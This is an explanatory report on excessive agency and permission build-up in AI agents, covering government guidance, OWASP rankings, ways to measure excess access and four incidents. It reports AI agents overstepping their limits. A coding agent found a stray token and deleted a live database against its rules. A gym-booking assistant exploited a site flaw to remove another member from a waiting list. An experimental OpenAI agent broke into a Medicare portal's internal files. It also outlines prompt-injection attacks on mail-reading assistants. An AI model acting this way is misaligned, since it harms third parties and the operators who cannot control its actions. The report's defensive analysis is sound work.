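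Home Affairs can also issue mandatory directions. In February 2025 it ordered departments to remove the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products and prevent their use (Mallesons, *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, 2025). A direction on agents' permissions would be harder to write and enforce than a ban on one company's products, because a department would have to examine every agent's access.

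### Contracts, insurance and European law

Contracts can extend security rules to private companies. Under the PSPF, a business that handles classified Australian information may have to sign an agreement to apply the relevant parts of the framework. The UK's Ministry of Defence expects basic cyber security certification to become a requirement for British defence suppliers, according to its *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 Issue 4* (2026).

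The United States has recently used contracts to influence AI products. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026, about three months, to update their procurement policies. Vendors have to provide acceptable-use policies, user guides and a way for users to give feedback. The memorandum concerns political neutrality, not security, but OMB could use the same method to make vendors that want federal business disclose every permission an agent needs.

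Insurers and sector regulators could also give the guidance more force without a new law. An insurer might charge a company more if its agents can delete records without approval. A banking regulator might check banks against the agencies' limits during inspections.

The European Union's AI Act is already law, but the EU has deferred its human oversight duties for systems classed as high-risk until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them will have to assign competent people to do so. These duties will cover some agents, but a system's classification depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk even if it could only read CVs. An agent with permission to delete a company's files might not, although under the joint guidance it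 would be considered the more dangerous of the two.

### How the same governments use AI

Some of the six agencies' governments are promoting wider use of AI in security. In a June executive order, Trump told CISA to expand programmes that offer AI-enabled defensive tools. CISA must also help federal agencies, local authorities and organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the agency would also give federal bodies access to an AI platform.

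These plans cover who gets the tools but don't specify what the tools can access once an organisation installs them. The tools could need very different levels of access. A model that explains a suspicious email to an analyst needs very little, while an agent that disconnects infected computers needs permission to change the network.

The need to act quickly makes the low-risk rule hard to keep in cyber defence. John Harmon, a vice president at Elastic and a former NSA analyst, told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. He argued that agents should help sort and respond to threats while people oversee critical decisions. Elastic sells security software, so it has an interest in this argument.

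Australia has been more cautious about buying advanced models. Its PSPF advisory told departments that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". According to Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*, ASD nevertheless suggests using AI for cyber defence tasks such as scanning source code, helping to sort incidents and planning how to restore systems. These tasks may involve sensitive information, but an AI system could do much of the work without permission to change anything.

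### What surveys show about compliance

The most relevant survey, sponsored by Netskope, was conducted in May 2026 by the research firm Market Connections, which surveyed 275 IT and security leaders in US federal civilian and defence agencies. Market Connections and GovExec's *From Policy to Practice* reports that only 11% had fully integrated AI into their zero trust systems, and 24% had real visibility into what AI does through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. Just 13% enforced security policy consistently across agents, applications, devices and cloud services.

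The 24% figure is the most worrying for anyone trying to control agents, because agents do much of their work through APIs. An agency that cannot see API requests will struggle to tell whether an agent uses all its permissions or misuses them.

The survey took place in the month the guidance came out, which was too early to measure how agencies responded, so it can only serve as a baseline. These figures also don't show how many agencies keep a register of agents, name an owner for each agent or regularly review its access. Kovalsky presents the 11% as a share of agencies, but the respondents were individual leaders, and several may have worked for the same agency.

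The survey's sponsor, Netskope, also has an interest in the results, because it sells products that address the weaknesses the survey describes. Market Connections and GovExec report "near-universal agreement" that organisations must govern AI like any other identity, but the closest figure Kovalsky gives is 78%. According to Netskope's playbook, 28% of respondents considered their security systems prepared for wider use of AI, and only 9% of those in the Department of War did. These figures reflect respondents' opinions, and an independent audit might find that their systems are more or less prepared.

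Based on a survey with Strata Identity, which sells identity software, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) similarly concluded that agents are spreading in companies faster than identity and security frameworks can adapt.

### Can a rule without a penalty change anything?

A sceptic would say that the low-risk rule changes very little, because only organisations that were already careful will follow it. The agencies never define "low-risk", so a company can call almost any task low-risk, and it faces no penalty if the agencies disagree.

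Compliance rates for compulsory rules give this objection some support. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) reported that 92% of Australian government entities were rated effective overall in complying with the PSPF in 2024–25, but only 79% were in technology security, which includes cyber security. These figures are not about agents, but if about a fifth of entities fall short of rules they must follow, compliance with voluntary limits may well be lower.

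A published standard can matter in court even if nobody enforces it beforehand. Suppose a company's agent deletes thousands of customer records because the company never required human approval for deletions. Customers who sued for negligence would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care. They could cite the joint guidance as evidence that the danger was well known and that six government agencies had recommended a simple precaution. The company could point to the disclaimer, but a court can treat a document as evidence of good practice without treating it as law.

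The negligence argument is much stronger for the specific limits than for the low-risk rule. A court could readily establish whether an agent had permission to edit logs or whether a person had approved a deletion, but it would have far more trouble deciding whether a task was low-risk. The argument also rests on general legal principles, and only a ruling that relied on the guidance would show how much weight judges give it.

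Under Australia's authorisation process, an officer can refuse an agent before it causes any harm, so the process doesn't depend on a lawsuit. It also makes responsibility clearer. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security principles* (2026), the board or executive committee is accountable for keeping AI "secure, controllable, human-supervised". An authorising officer has to accept or reject the risks of a particular system. But the officer may decide that an agent's benefits justify using it for work that the joint guidance would rule out.

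## What is excessive agency, and why do agents accumulate permissions?

Excessive agency is a weakness in which an AI application can do more than its purpose requires, so that a bad output from its model can cause real damage. The term comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the weakness by its effect, regardless of why the model went wrong, such as by inventing a fact, misreading a vague request, or following instructions that an attacker hid in an email. An application can have this weakness for months without harm, because the extra access matters only once the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it.

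### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP attributes excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. All three appear in its example of a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant has to read the user's mailbox, so the developer connects it to a ready-made plugin that can also send messages. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The model follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

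The plugin has a function for sending email, which the assistant doesn't need for summarising. Its login to the email service also allows sending, and the assistant sends messages without asking the user. OWASP suggests a fix for each fault: a plugin that can only read email, a login with read-only scope, and a rule that the user must review every message and press "send". Any one of these could have stopped the attack, although the last depends on the user noticing that something is wrong.

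A function is an operation that a tool offers to the model, while a permission is a right that the email service grants to the tool's credential. Suppose the plugin can only read messages but its credential also allows sending. The model can't send anything through the plugin, but an attacker who steals the credential can. If the plugin can send but its credential is read-only, the email service will refuse its requests to send.

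OWASP's other examples of excessive permissions include a tool that only needs to read a database but logs in with an account that can also add, change and delete records. Another fetches documents for one user through a privileged account that can open everyone's files. OWASP's example of excessive autonomy is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. That tool may well need permission to delete, so removing permissions would not solve the problem.

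### How the entry changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, excessive agency was eighth on OWASP's first list of risks for applications built on large language models. The entry, numbered *LLM08*, already named the same three causes and included malicious plugins among the things that could make a model misbehave. The 2025 edition moved the entry up to sixth and added other agents compromised by an attacker to those things.

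In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already discussed excessive agency but needed to cover agent security in more depth. The new list has no entry called "excessive agency" and covers the subject under several other entries. "Tool Misuse" covers agents that use legitimate tools destructively. "Identity & Privilege Abuse" covers agents that operate far beyond their intended scope, for example with leaked credentials.

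TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reported that the new list introduces a principle of "least agency", which gives an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. Both principles could let an agent delete documents if its task requires it, but least agency might also require the agent to ask a person before each deletion.

OWASP kept excessive agency on its general list too, and in August 2026 moved it from sixth place to third, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. Unbounded consumption, the risk that someone runs up huge computing costs, rose four places. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application security products, wrongly calls excessive agency's climb the biggest on the list.

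The 2026 ranking was the first to use incident data. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, said in OWASP's (2026) announcement that excessive agency was the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly.

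That agreement is some evidence that the concern is justified. But the ranking mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, and it doesn't measure how many agents have too much access. The incident data also have gaps. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone, and OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it so hard that fewer clean exploits reach public databases.

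### How can excess access be measured?

OWASP's definition compares what an application can do with what it needs to do. For permissions, we can make this comparison exact with three sets. Let G be the permissions an agent has been granted, N the permissions its approved task needs, and U the permissions it used over some period, such as the past month. The agent's excess access is G minus N, the permissions in G that are not in N. Its unused access is G minus U.

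Suppose an agent that schedules meetings for an employee called Maria has six permissions:

| Permission in G | Does the task need it (N)? | Did the agent use it last month (U)? |
|---|---|---|
| Read Maria's calendar | Yes | Yes |
| Change entries in Maria's calendar | Yes | Yes |
| Look up addresses in the company directory | Yes | Yes |
| Book the boardroom | Yes | No |
| Read Maria's mailbox | No | Yes |
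| Delete Maria's whole calendar | No | No |

The agent's excess permissions are reading Maria's mailbox and deleting the calendar, while its unused permissions are booking the boardroom and deleting the calendar. There are two of each, so counting them would not show the difference. An administrator who removed every unused permission would stop the agent from booking the boardroom for the next quarterly meeting and leave it with access to the mailbox, which it had been searching for addresses that were also in the directory.

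The mailbox example shows that an agent can use a permission it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) says that agents often choose an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would be enough. Each time, the logs record the use of the excess permission, and someone who reads them later may conclude that the agent needs it.

N is the hardest set to establish because someone has to decide what the task requires, and the answer can change from one request to the next. *SkillScope* (2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. It notes that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and over-privileged for another.

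*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that if a general-purpose agent has a fixed set of permissions that covers all its tasks, that set will often exceed what any particular task requires. Even if the administrator cut the scheduling agent's permissions down to exactly N, the agent could still book the boardroom while arranging a lunch.

The result also depends on how finely a system divides its permissions. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), current agents offer only limited control over privileges. IronClaw, for example, has four permissions for its sandboxed tools, including one for reading files in the workspace. If a task needs one file but the only available permission covers the whole workspace, a count of permissions will show no excess, even though the agent can read every other file there.

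Counting also treats a harmless permission and a dangerous one as equal. *Ajar* (2026) deals with this by weighting excess access by the harm it could do. It tests defences that allow or refuse an agent's calls to its tools, and sorts the calls that a task doesn't need into four levels:

| Type of unneeded call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible reading or drafting that affects only the user | 1 |
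| Reversible action that affects a third party | 3 |
| Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible action that affects a third party or money | 27 |

The score, called over-privilege leakage, is the total weight of the unneeded calls that a defence allows, divided by the total weight of all unneeded calls in the test, so a lower score is better. In the scheduling example, reading the mailbox would have a weight of 1, and deleting the calendar would have a weight of 9 if nobody could restore it. A defence that blocked only the deletion would score 1/10, or 10%, while one that blocked only the reading would score 90%. Both block one of the two calls, but the first prevents much more harm.

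These scores depend on the choice of weights. Reading a mailbox is reversible in that it changes nothing, but if the agent passes on what it reads, nobody can undo the disclosure.

A defence could get a perfect leakage score by refusing every call. *Ajar* therefore also measures sufficiency, the share of required calls that get through. A low score corresponds to a different gap, N minus G, which contains the permissions a task needs but the agent lacks.

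### Why can harmless permissions be dangerous together?

An agent with no excess permissions can still be dangerous. For example, an agent that answers a sales team's email has to read private messages and send messages to people outside the company, so both permissions belong in N. If it could only read messages, it couldn't email confidential ones to anyone outside. If it could only send them, it might send something embarrassing but would have no private mail to disclose. An agent with both permissions can follow instructions hidden in an attacker's email and forward the attacker a confidential contract.

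*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss this sort of risk. An agent may read something, transform it, write it to another system and trigger a workflow there. The whole chain may be harmful even if each step looks innocuous.

The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent with n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five permissions make 10 pairs and ten make 45. An eleventh would add ten more pairs, most of them harmless, but a reviewer who looks only at the new permission will not check any of them. Some dangerous chains also need three or more permissions.

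An agent's reach can also extend beyond its own permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others. Someone reviewing which files the agent can open would find nothing wrong, even though the agent could give another user access to all the sensitive ones.

An agent's reach also depends on which other agents will act on its requests. Suppose Maria's scheduling agent has no permission to spend money but can ask an AI travel agent to book hotels on the company's credit card. If the travel agent accepts every request, the scheduling agent can in effect spend the company's money. Its greatest possible reach is G plus the permissions of every agent that it can direct, whether directly or through other agents. Its actual reach is smaller if some of those agents refuse bad requests.

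The scheduling agent's reach can therefore grow without any change to G. If an administrator raises the travel agent's spending limit, an attacker who controls the scheduling agent can do more damage, but the scheduling agent's own account will look the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say in their joint guidance that an attacker who takes over one agent can also affect the agents that fully trust it.

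### How does access build up?

Permission accumulation is the growth of an agent's access beyond what someone approved. The agencies call it "scope creep", but they also use the term for access that was too broad from the start. Each step can seem reasonable to the person who takes it.

Agents often acquire excess permissions during a pilot project. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they can carry out tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials at the outset. A developer who isn't sure whether an agent needs the contracts folder has a good reason to include it, because a missing permission would make the agent fail during a demonstration to the managers deciding whether to fund it, and nobody would notice an extra one. If the pilot goes well, the company may put the agent into regular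 use with the same permissions.

Agents can also inherit access from roles that administrators designed for people. TechRepublic notes that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or a system. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent that takes over invoice checking from a purchasing clerk may receive the clerk's whole role. If the company later lets clerks open new supplier accounts, the agent gains that ability too, perhaps without anyone considering it.

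Developers then add tools one at a time. An agent that schedules meetings gets access to a video-calling service, then to the customer database so that it can find phone numbers, and later to a notes program. Each request is small compared with the access the agent already has, so it is easy to approve. Old tools may also stay connected after developers stop using them. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer tries a plugin and replaces it with a better one, but the first plugin remains available to the agent.

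Adding a permission is usually much easier than removing one. When an employee reports that the agent can't open a folder, an administrator can fix the problem in a minute, and the employee will be grateful. To remove a permission safely, the administrator has to find out whether anything still depends on it, including jobs that run once a year. He gets the blame if the removal breaks something, but nobody will thank him for preventing an accident. An administrator who isn't sure will probably leave the permission in place.

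*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, citing earlier research, says that excess authority persists because the people and programs that hold it never use most of it. An unused permission causes no errors or complaints, so nobody has a reason to review it until someone misuses it.

The problem gets worse if nobody is responsible for the agent. When an employee leaves, the personnel department can tell the IT department to close her account. But an agent she set up may keep running under its own account, and her departure doesn't automatically prompt anyone to review it. A new administrator can list what the agent is able to do, but without someone who knows what the agent is for, he can't tell which permissions are excessive.

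Finally, other agents and business processes start to depend on the agent. For example, an accounting program may rely on a report that the agent produces each night. Removing one of the agent's permissions could then break something in a different department, and the administrator may not know about the connection.

### The procurement agent

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrates several of these causes with its hypothetical procurement agent, the confused deputy that approves an attacker's payments. An organisation sets up the agent to autonomously manage purchase approvals and communicate with vendors. It gives the agent broad access "to reduce friction" and evaluates these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent. Over the following months, other agents start to depend on the procurement agent's output and trust it without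 checking.

An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alerts go off, and the logs look normal, so the attack takes longer to discover.

The agencies never mention anyone giving the procurement agent new permissions after its launch. G may have stayed the same while more agents came to trust the procurement agent. The same compromise would therefore have done more harm after a year than in the first week. A better review at the start could have caught the broad access, but not the dependencies that formed later.

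The compromised tool was described as "low-risk", which may have been accurate for the tool by itself. It became dangerous because it was connected to an agent that could approve payments. A company that rates its tools one by one, without looking at the agents that use them, could miss this kind of risk.

Stricter permissions would have reduced the damage but probably not prevented it. The organisation could have given the agent read-only access to contracts, for example, so that the attacker couldn't rewrite them. But an agent that manages purchase approvals needs some power to approve purchases, and an attacker who controls its inputs could misuse that power.

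### How common is excess access?

Measuring G minus N requires knowing what each agent's task needs, which a company may never have written down. Many of the available figures therefore measure something slightly different. For example, some security software companies publish figures showing that cloud accounts use few of their permissions. These figures measure unused access, G minus U, and cover ordinary software accounts as well as agents.

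Research on another kind of automation suggests that excess access is normal when nobody has a strong reason to prevent it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites research that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. These workflows are scripts that run automatically when, for example, a programmer changes some code. They follow fixed steps, so working out what access they need should be easier than it is for an agent. However, the figure doesn't show how much excess access each workflow had, or how often companies give agents too much.

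Researchers have begun to build tests for agents themselves. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes several. FORTIS measures, on a five-level scale, whether agents choose skills and tools with more privilege than they need. GrantBox measures how agents misuse privileges under attack, and AuthBench tests whether models can write a least-privilege set of permissions for a task. These tests can show how a model behaves when it has a choice of tools or permissions, but they don't measure what permissions companies have granted.

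The most detailed evidence about the people who grant access comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). In its online study, 205 adults in the United States read short imaginary scenarios in which they trained a futuristic personal assistant, partly by deciding what data it could share with its tools. For each type of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it.

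The researchers used a language model to generate questions about areas of life such as travel, health and finance. Three of them reviewed the questions and removed redundant ones, which left 65. The researchers themselves also decided in advance which data each task needed (N). Each participant answered 20 questions about permissions, five of which included data that the task didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

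Most participants still gave the assistant too much access. Only 3.0% never shared unnecessary data, and 90% overshared in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Nobody made the right choice for every type of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the types.

Participants also made the opposite mistake, with 91.1% at least once withholding data that a task needed. Their decisions seem to have depended partly on how sensitive the data sounded. They withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task required them, but overshared the name of a workspace on the messaging service Slack in 88.9% of cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that participants may not have been sure whether the assistant needed the workspace name.

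The study also asked participants which data they thought the assistant would need. When they wrongly believed it needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they knew it didn't, they still shared the data nearly 38% of the time. Better information would therefore probably help people set permissions, but it wouldn't eliminate oversharing.

It is hard to know whether people would do better or worse in real life. Wu and colleagues asked participants about their privacy concerns at the start, which tends to make people more cautious, and repeated the warning with each question. A busy person who sees no warning might share more. But participants had no real data at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be with their own passport details. Some errors may also reflect disagreement with the researchers about what a task needs.

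The study covered consumers sharing personal data, so its percentages don't apply to administrators who decide whether an agent may change records or make payments. Administrators should know more about the systems involved, but they also find it hard to judge what an agent will need before it starts work.

The "always share" option is the most relevant to accumulation because, in a real system, the assistant would keep its access to the data for later tasks until the user changed the setting. Participants chose this option in 30.2% of cases where they wrongly believed that the assistant needed the data.

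## What harm has excess access caused?

Access that companies had granted an agent, or left within its reach, has led to serious damage at least twice. In August 2025 a thief used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy customer records from other companies. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. Two other incidents had a different cause, because the agents exploited flaws in someone else's website to do things nobody had given them permission to do. An assistant that was booking a gym class removed another customer from the waiting list, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

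These four cases can't show how often agents cause harm. We know about them because they made the news, and a company whose agent deletes a few files has little reason to tell anyone. Most of the details come from people with an interest in the story, or from outlets repeating someone else's report.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, a service that holds their customer records. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, so whoever held a company's token could get into its Salesforce account without a password.

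In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's records, then retrieved them. One query asked for up to 10,000 support cases at once. The attacker then deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

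Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker wanted credentials and searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The customer records themselves were probably not the main target. If an employee had pasted a password into a support case, an attacker who stole a chat agent's token could get into a system that the agent had never used.

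Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Some of them may not have lost data. CyberScoop reported the same figure, but its source was Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts who described the theft, so its report is not independent confirmation.

The attacker caused the harm by stealing tokens and presenting them directly to Salesforce, which accepted them. The AI model behind Drift played no part in the theft. Larsen and colleagues don't explain how the attacker got the tokens.

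Each customer had granted Drift its access by connecting it to Salesforce. How much of that access was excessive is hard to judge without knowing what each company used Drift for. A sales agent may well need to look up an account or a sales opportunity, but it is less clear why it would need to export thousands of support cases.

The attacker also stole tokens for a related product, Drift Email, and used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't open other mailboxes at the same companies. The damage would have been much worse if each token had covered a company's entire email system.

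On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Google later revoked the Drift Email tokens. Revoking the tokens cut off the attacker's access but couldn't recover the copied data. Google advised affected companies to search their records for exposed passwords and keys, replace them, and check whether the attacker had used them.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

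PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on, along with all the backups stored in the same volume. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

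The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it searched local files for another way to get access and found a Railway token with broad permissions. It then used the token to delete a storage volume, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

PocketOS had reportedly created the token to manage web domains. Its staff hadn't realised that it also allowed deletions, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The token therefore had far more permissions than its purpose required. Nobody had given it to the agent for this task, but the agent could read the file that contained it.

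The agent made the deletion by mistake, with no thief or outside instruction involved. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge advised caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. A model can give a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its earlier output. In any case, Railway checked only the token, so the rules in the agent's instructions couldn't block the request.

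Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the wider AI industry for the incident. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* put more of the responsibility on PocketOS, saying it had used the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. But Hackread says the agent was working in a staging environment, which is a test copy of a system. Both accounts may be partly right. If the agent started in staging and found a token that also worked on the live system, PocketOS had set up separate environments without separating their permissions.

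The Verge and Particle.news reported that the data was eventually recovered. PocketOS was fortunate, because the request that deleted its database had also deleted its most recent backups. Railway has since introduced a delay before deletions take effect.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026 an Australian technology worker called Andrew asked OpenClaw, an AI assistant running a Claude model, to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026), citing ABC News, reported that the assistant found a flaw in the gym's website that let it book classes months earlier than the system normally allowed. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber emergency response team, gave the difference as weeks rather than months.

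Andrew then asked whether the assistant could improve his position on a waiting list. It removed another member. AUSCERT says the assistant described this as part of testing its capabilities. Andrew asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. According to Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, the booking system didn't properly check whether a user was authorised to cancel a booking, and Andrew told the gym about the flaw.

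Andrew had presumably given the assistant access to his own gym account, which would let it book or cancel his classes. He had no right to cancel anyone else's booking, so he couldn't have given the assistant that right. The assistant could remove the other member only because the gym's system accepted the request.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) said in a notice that the AI assistant had completed a task for its user, Andrew, in a way he had not explicitly approved. ASD calls this specification gaming, where an agent technically achieves an objective but in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew's question, "can you improve my position?", may have made this more likely, since it could be a request for information or for action.

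ASD's notice and Android Authority's coverage both rely on the ABC News report, so they don't independently confirm the story. The other member lost only a place on a waiting list, and it is unclear whether they got it back. ASD responded by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Andrew had arguably done that, since few tasks are lower-risk than booking a gym class. The risk came from what the agent could do on the gym's website, so assessing the task alone would not have revealed it.

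### The Medicare statistics portal

The Medicare incident began when OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI's models should answer such questions from published statistics, the company explained, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI was still training and testing the model, didn't plan to release it, and was running it without the full safeguards of its public products.

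In June 2026 the agent sent requests to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that gives researchers summary data about Australia's public health insurance, and the portal refused some of them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. The model hadn't needed a private account or a password.

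OpenAI had given the agent a way to reach public websites, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had authorised it to open internal files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". Nobody told the agent to break in, so the cause was more like the gym assistant's misjudgement than the theft at Drift.

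OpenAI has given inconsistent accounts of what the agent obtained. The company said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online reports that OpenAI said in a later statement that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and summary statistics, and had written files to the server. Both times, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The later statement is probably more reliable about the credentials, since OpenAI had little reason to overstate the breach.

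OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian government sites. In Victoria, its agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system, although OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the system's information was meant to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get around the access controls. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had described the activity on all three sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

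Marles called the impact of the Medicare incident relatively minor, but the government still had to set up a taskforce and start a forensic investigation. It also asked for the portal's data to be moved off the ageing system. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a file the way PocketOS restored its database.

The breach also went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, 29 days later by writing to a public mailbox for security tips. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems hadn't detected the breach.

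### Excess permissions and access that nobody granted

Reviewing an agent's permissions can reveal access that the agent has been granted but doesn't need (G minus N in the earlier notation). Drift's access to Salesforce was in G, so a reviewer could have listed it and asked whether Drift needed all of it.

Andrew never gave the assistant permission to remove another gym member. He could have checked all the permissions he had given it and correctly concluded that they covered only his own bookings. Similarly, OpenAI could have searched its records for an agent with access to Medicare's internal files and found none. In both cases, what the agent could actually do depended on a flaw that the person reviewing its permissions had no reason to know about.

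PocketOS falls between these cases. The token gave excessive access, but it might not have appeared on a list of the agent's permissions, because nobody had assigned it to the agent. To find it, a reviewer would have had to check the files the agent could read and work out what each credential in them allowed. The exposed key in Victoria posed a similar problem for OpenAI, except that the key belonged to another organisation and OpenAI couldn't have replaced it with a narrower one.

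Someone who deploys an agent can still limit its functions to guard against access that nobody granted. An assistant that can only press the buttons on a gym's booking page may have fewer ways to find a flaw than one that can write and send its own web requests. The limit would reduce the risk of the assistant cancelling other people's bookings, even though neither version has permission to do so.

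As far as the published accounts show, none of the four incidents involved prompt injection, so defences against malicious instructions would not have prevented them. Four well-known cases are too poor a sample to conclude that prompt injection is rare or harmless. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models also exceeded their authority in safety tests in 2026.

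### Which controls would have helped?

The table compares five controls against the four incidents. An asterisk marks an inference about what would have happened with the control in place. The other entries are based on a statement from an organisation involved in the case or on a news report.

| Control | Drift | PocketOS | Gym booking | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower grant | Kept the email theft to connected accounts; could have limited the Salesforce exports* | A token for domains only could not have deleted the database* | Little effect, unless it also limited the requests the agent could send* | Little effect on file access, but tighter network limits could have reduced the risk* |
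| Expiring credential | Shorter sessions limit how long a thief can use them | Would have helped if the token had expired before the task* | No effect* | No effect, because the agent got in without an account or password* |
| Later review of permissions | Would have helped companies that no longer needed Drift* | Would have helped if it had covered tokens stored in files* | No effect* | No effect* |
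| Human approval | Would have helped if Salesforce had required it for large exports* | Would have helped if Railway had required it for deletions* | Would probably have saved the other member's place* | Possible for unusual requests, but impractical for every request* |
| Control on the other party's system | Revoking the tokens ended the access; better protection at Salesloft might have prevented the theft* | Railway now delays deletions, which would have left time to cancel this one* | A check on who may cancel a booking would have prevented the removal* | Another agency's access controls stopped similar attempts |

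Narrower permissions would have made the clearest difference at PocketOS. Even if the agent had made the same mistake, found the same file and sent the same request, Railway would have refused it. This depends on Railway offering a token that covers only domains. If every available token could delete volumes, PocketOS would have needed to keep the token out of the agent's reach instead.

Short-lived access tokens alone would have been a weak defence in the Drift attack, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, which can renew expired access tokens. Even if both had expired after a day, an attacker who moved quickly could have exported a great deal of data before then. Google still advised companies to set session time limits in Salesforce, which would at least shorten the period in which an attacker could keep taking data.

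Human approval works only if the service that carries out the action waits for a person's answer, and the agent can't supply that answer itself. The Drift attacker went straight to Salesforce, so an approval step inside Drift would never have appeared. An instruction to ask before deleting anything doesn't help if the agent ignores it and Railway accepts the request. If Railway had required only a second request saying "confirm", the agent could have sent that too.

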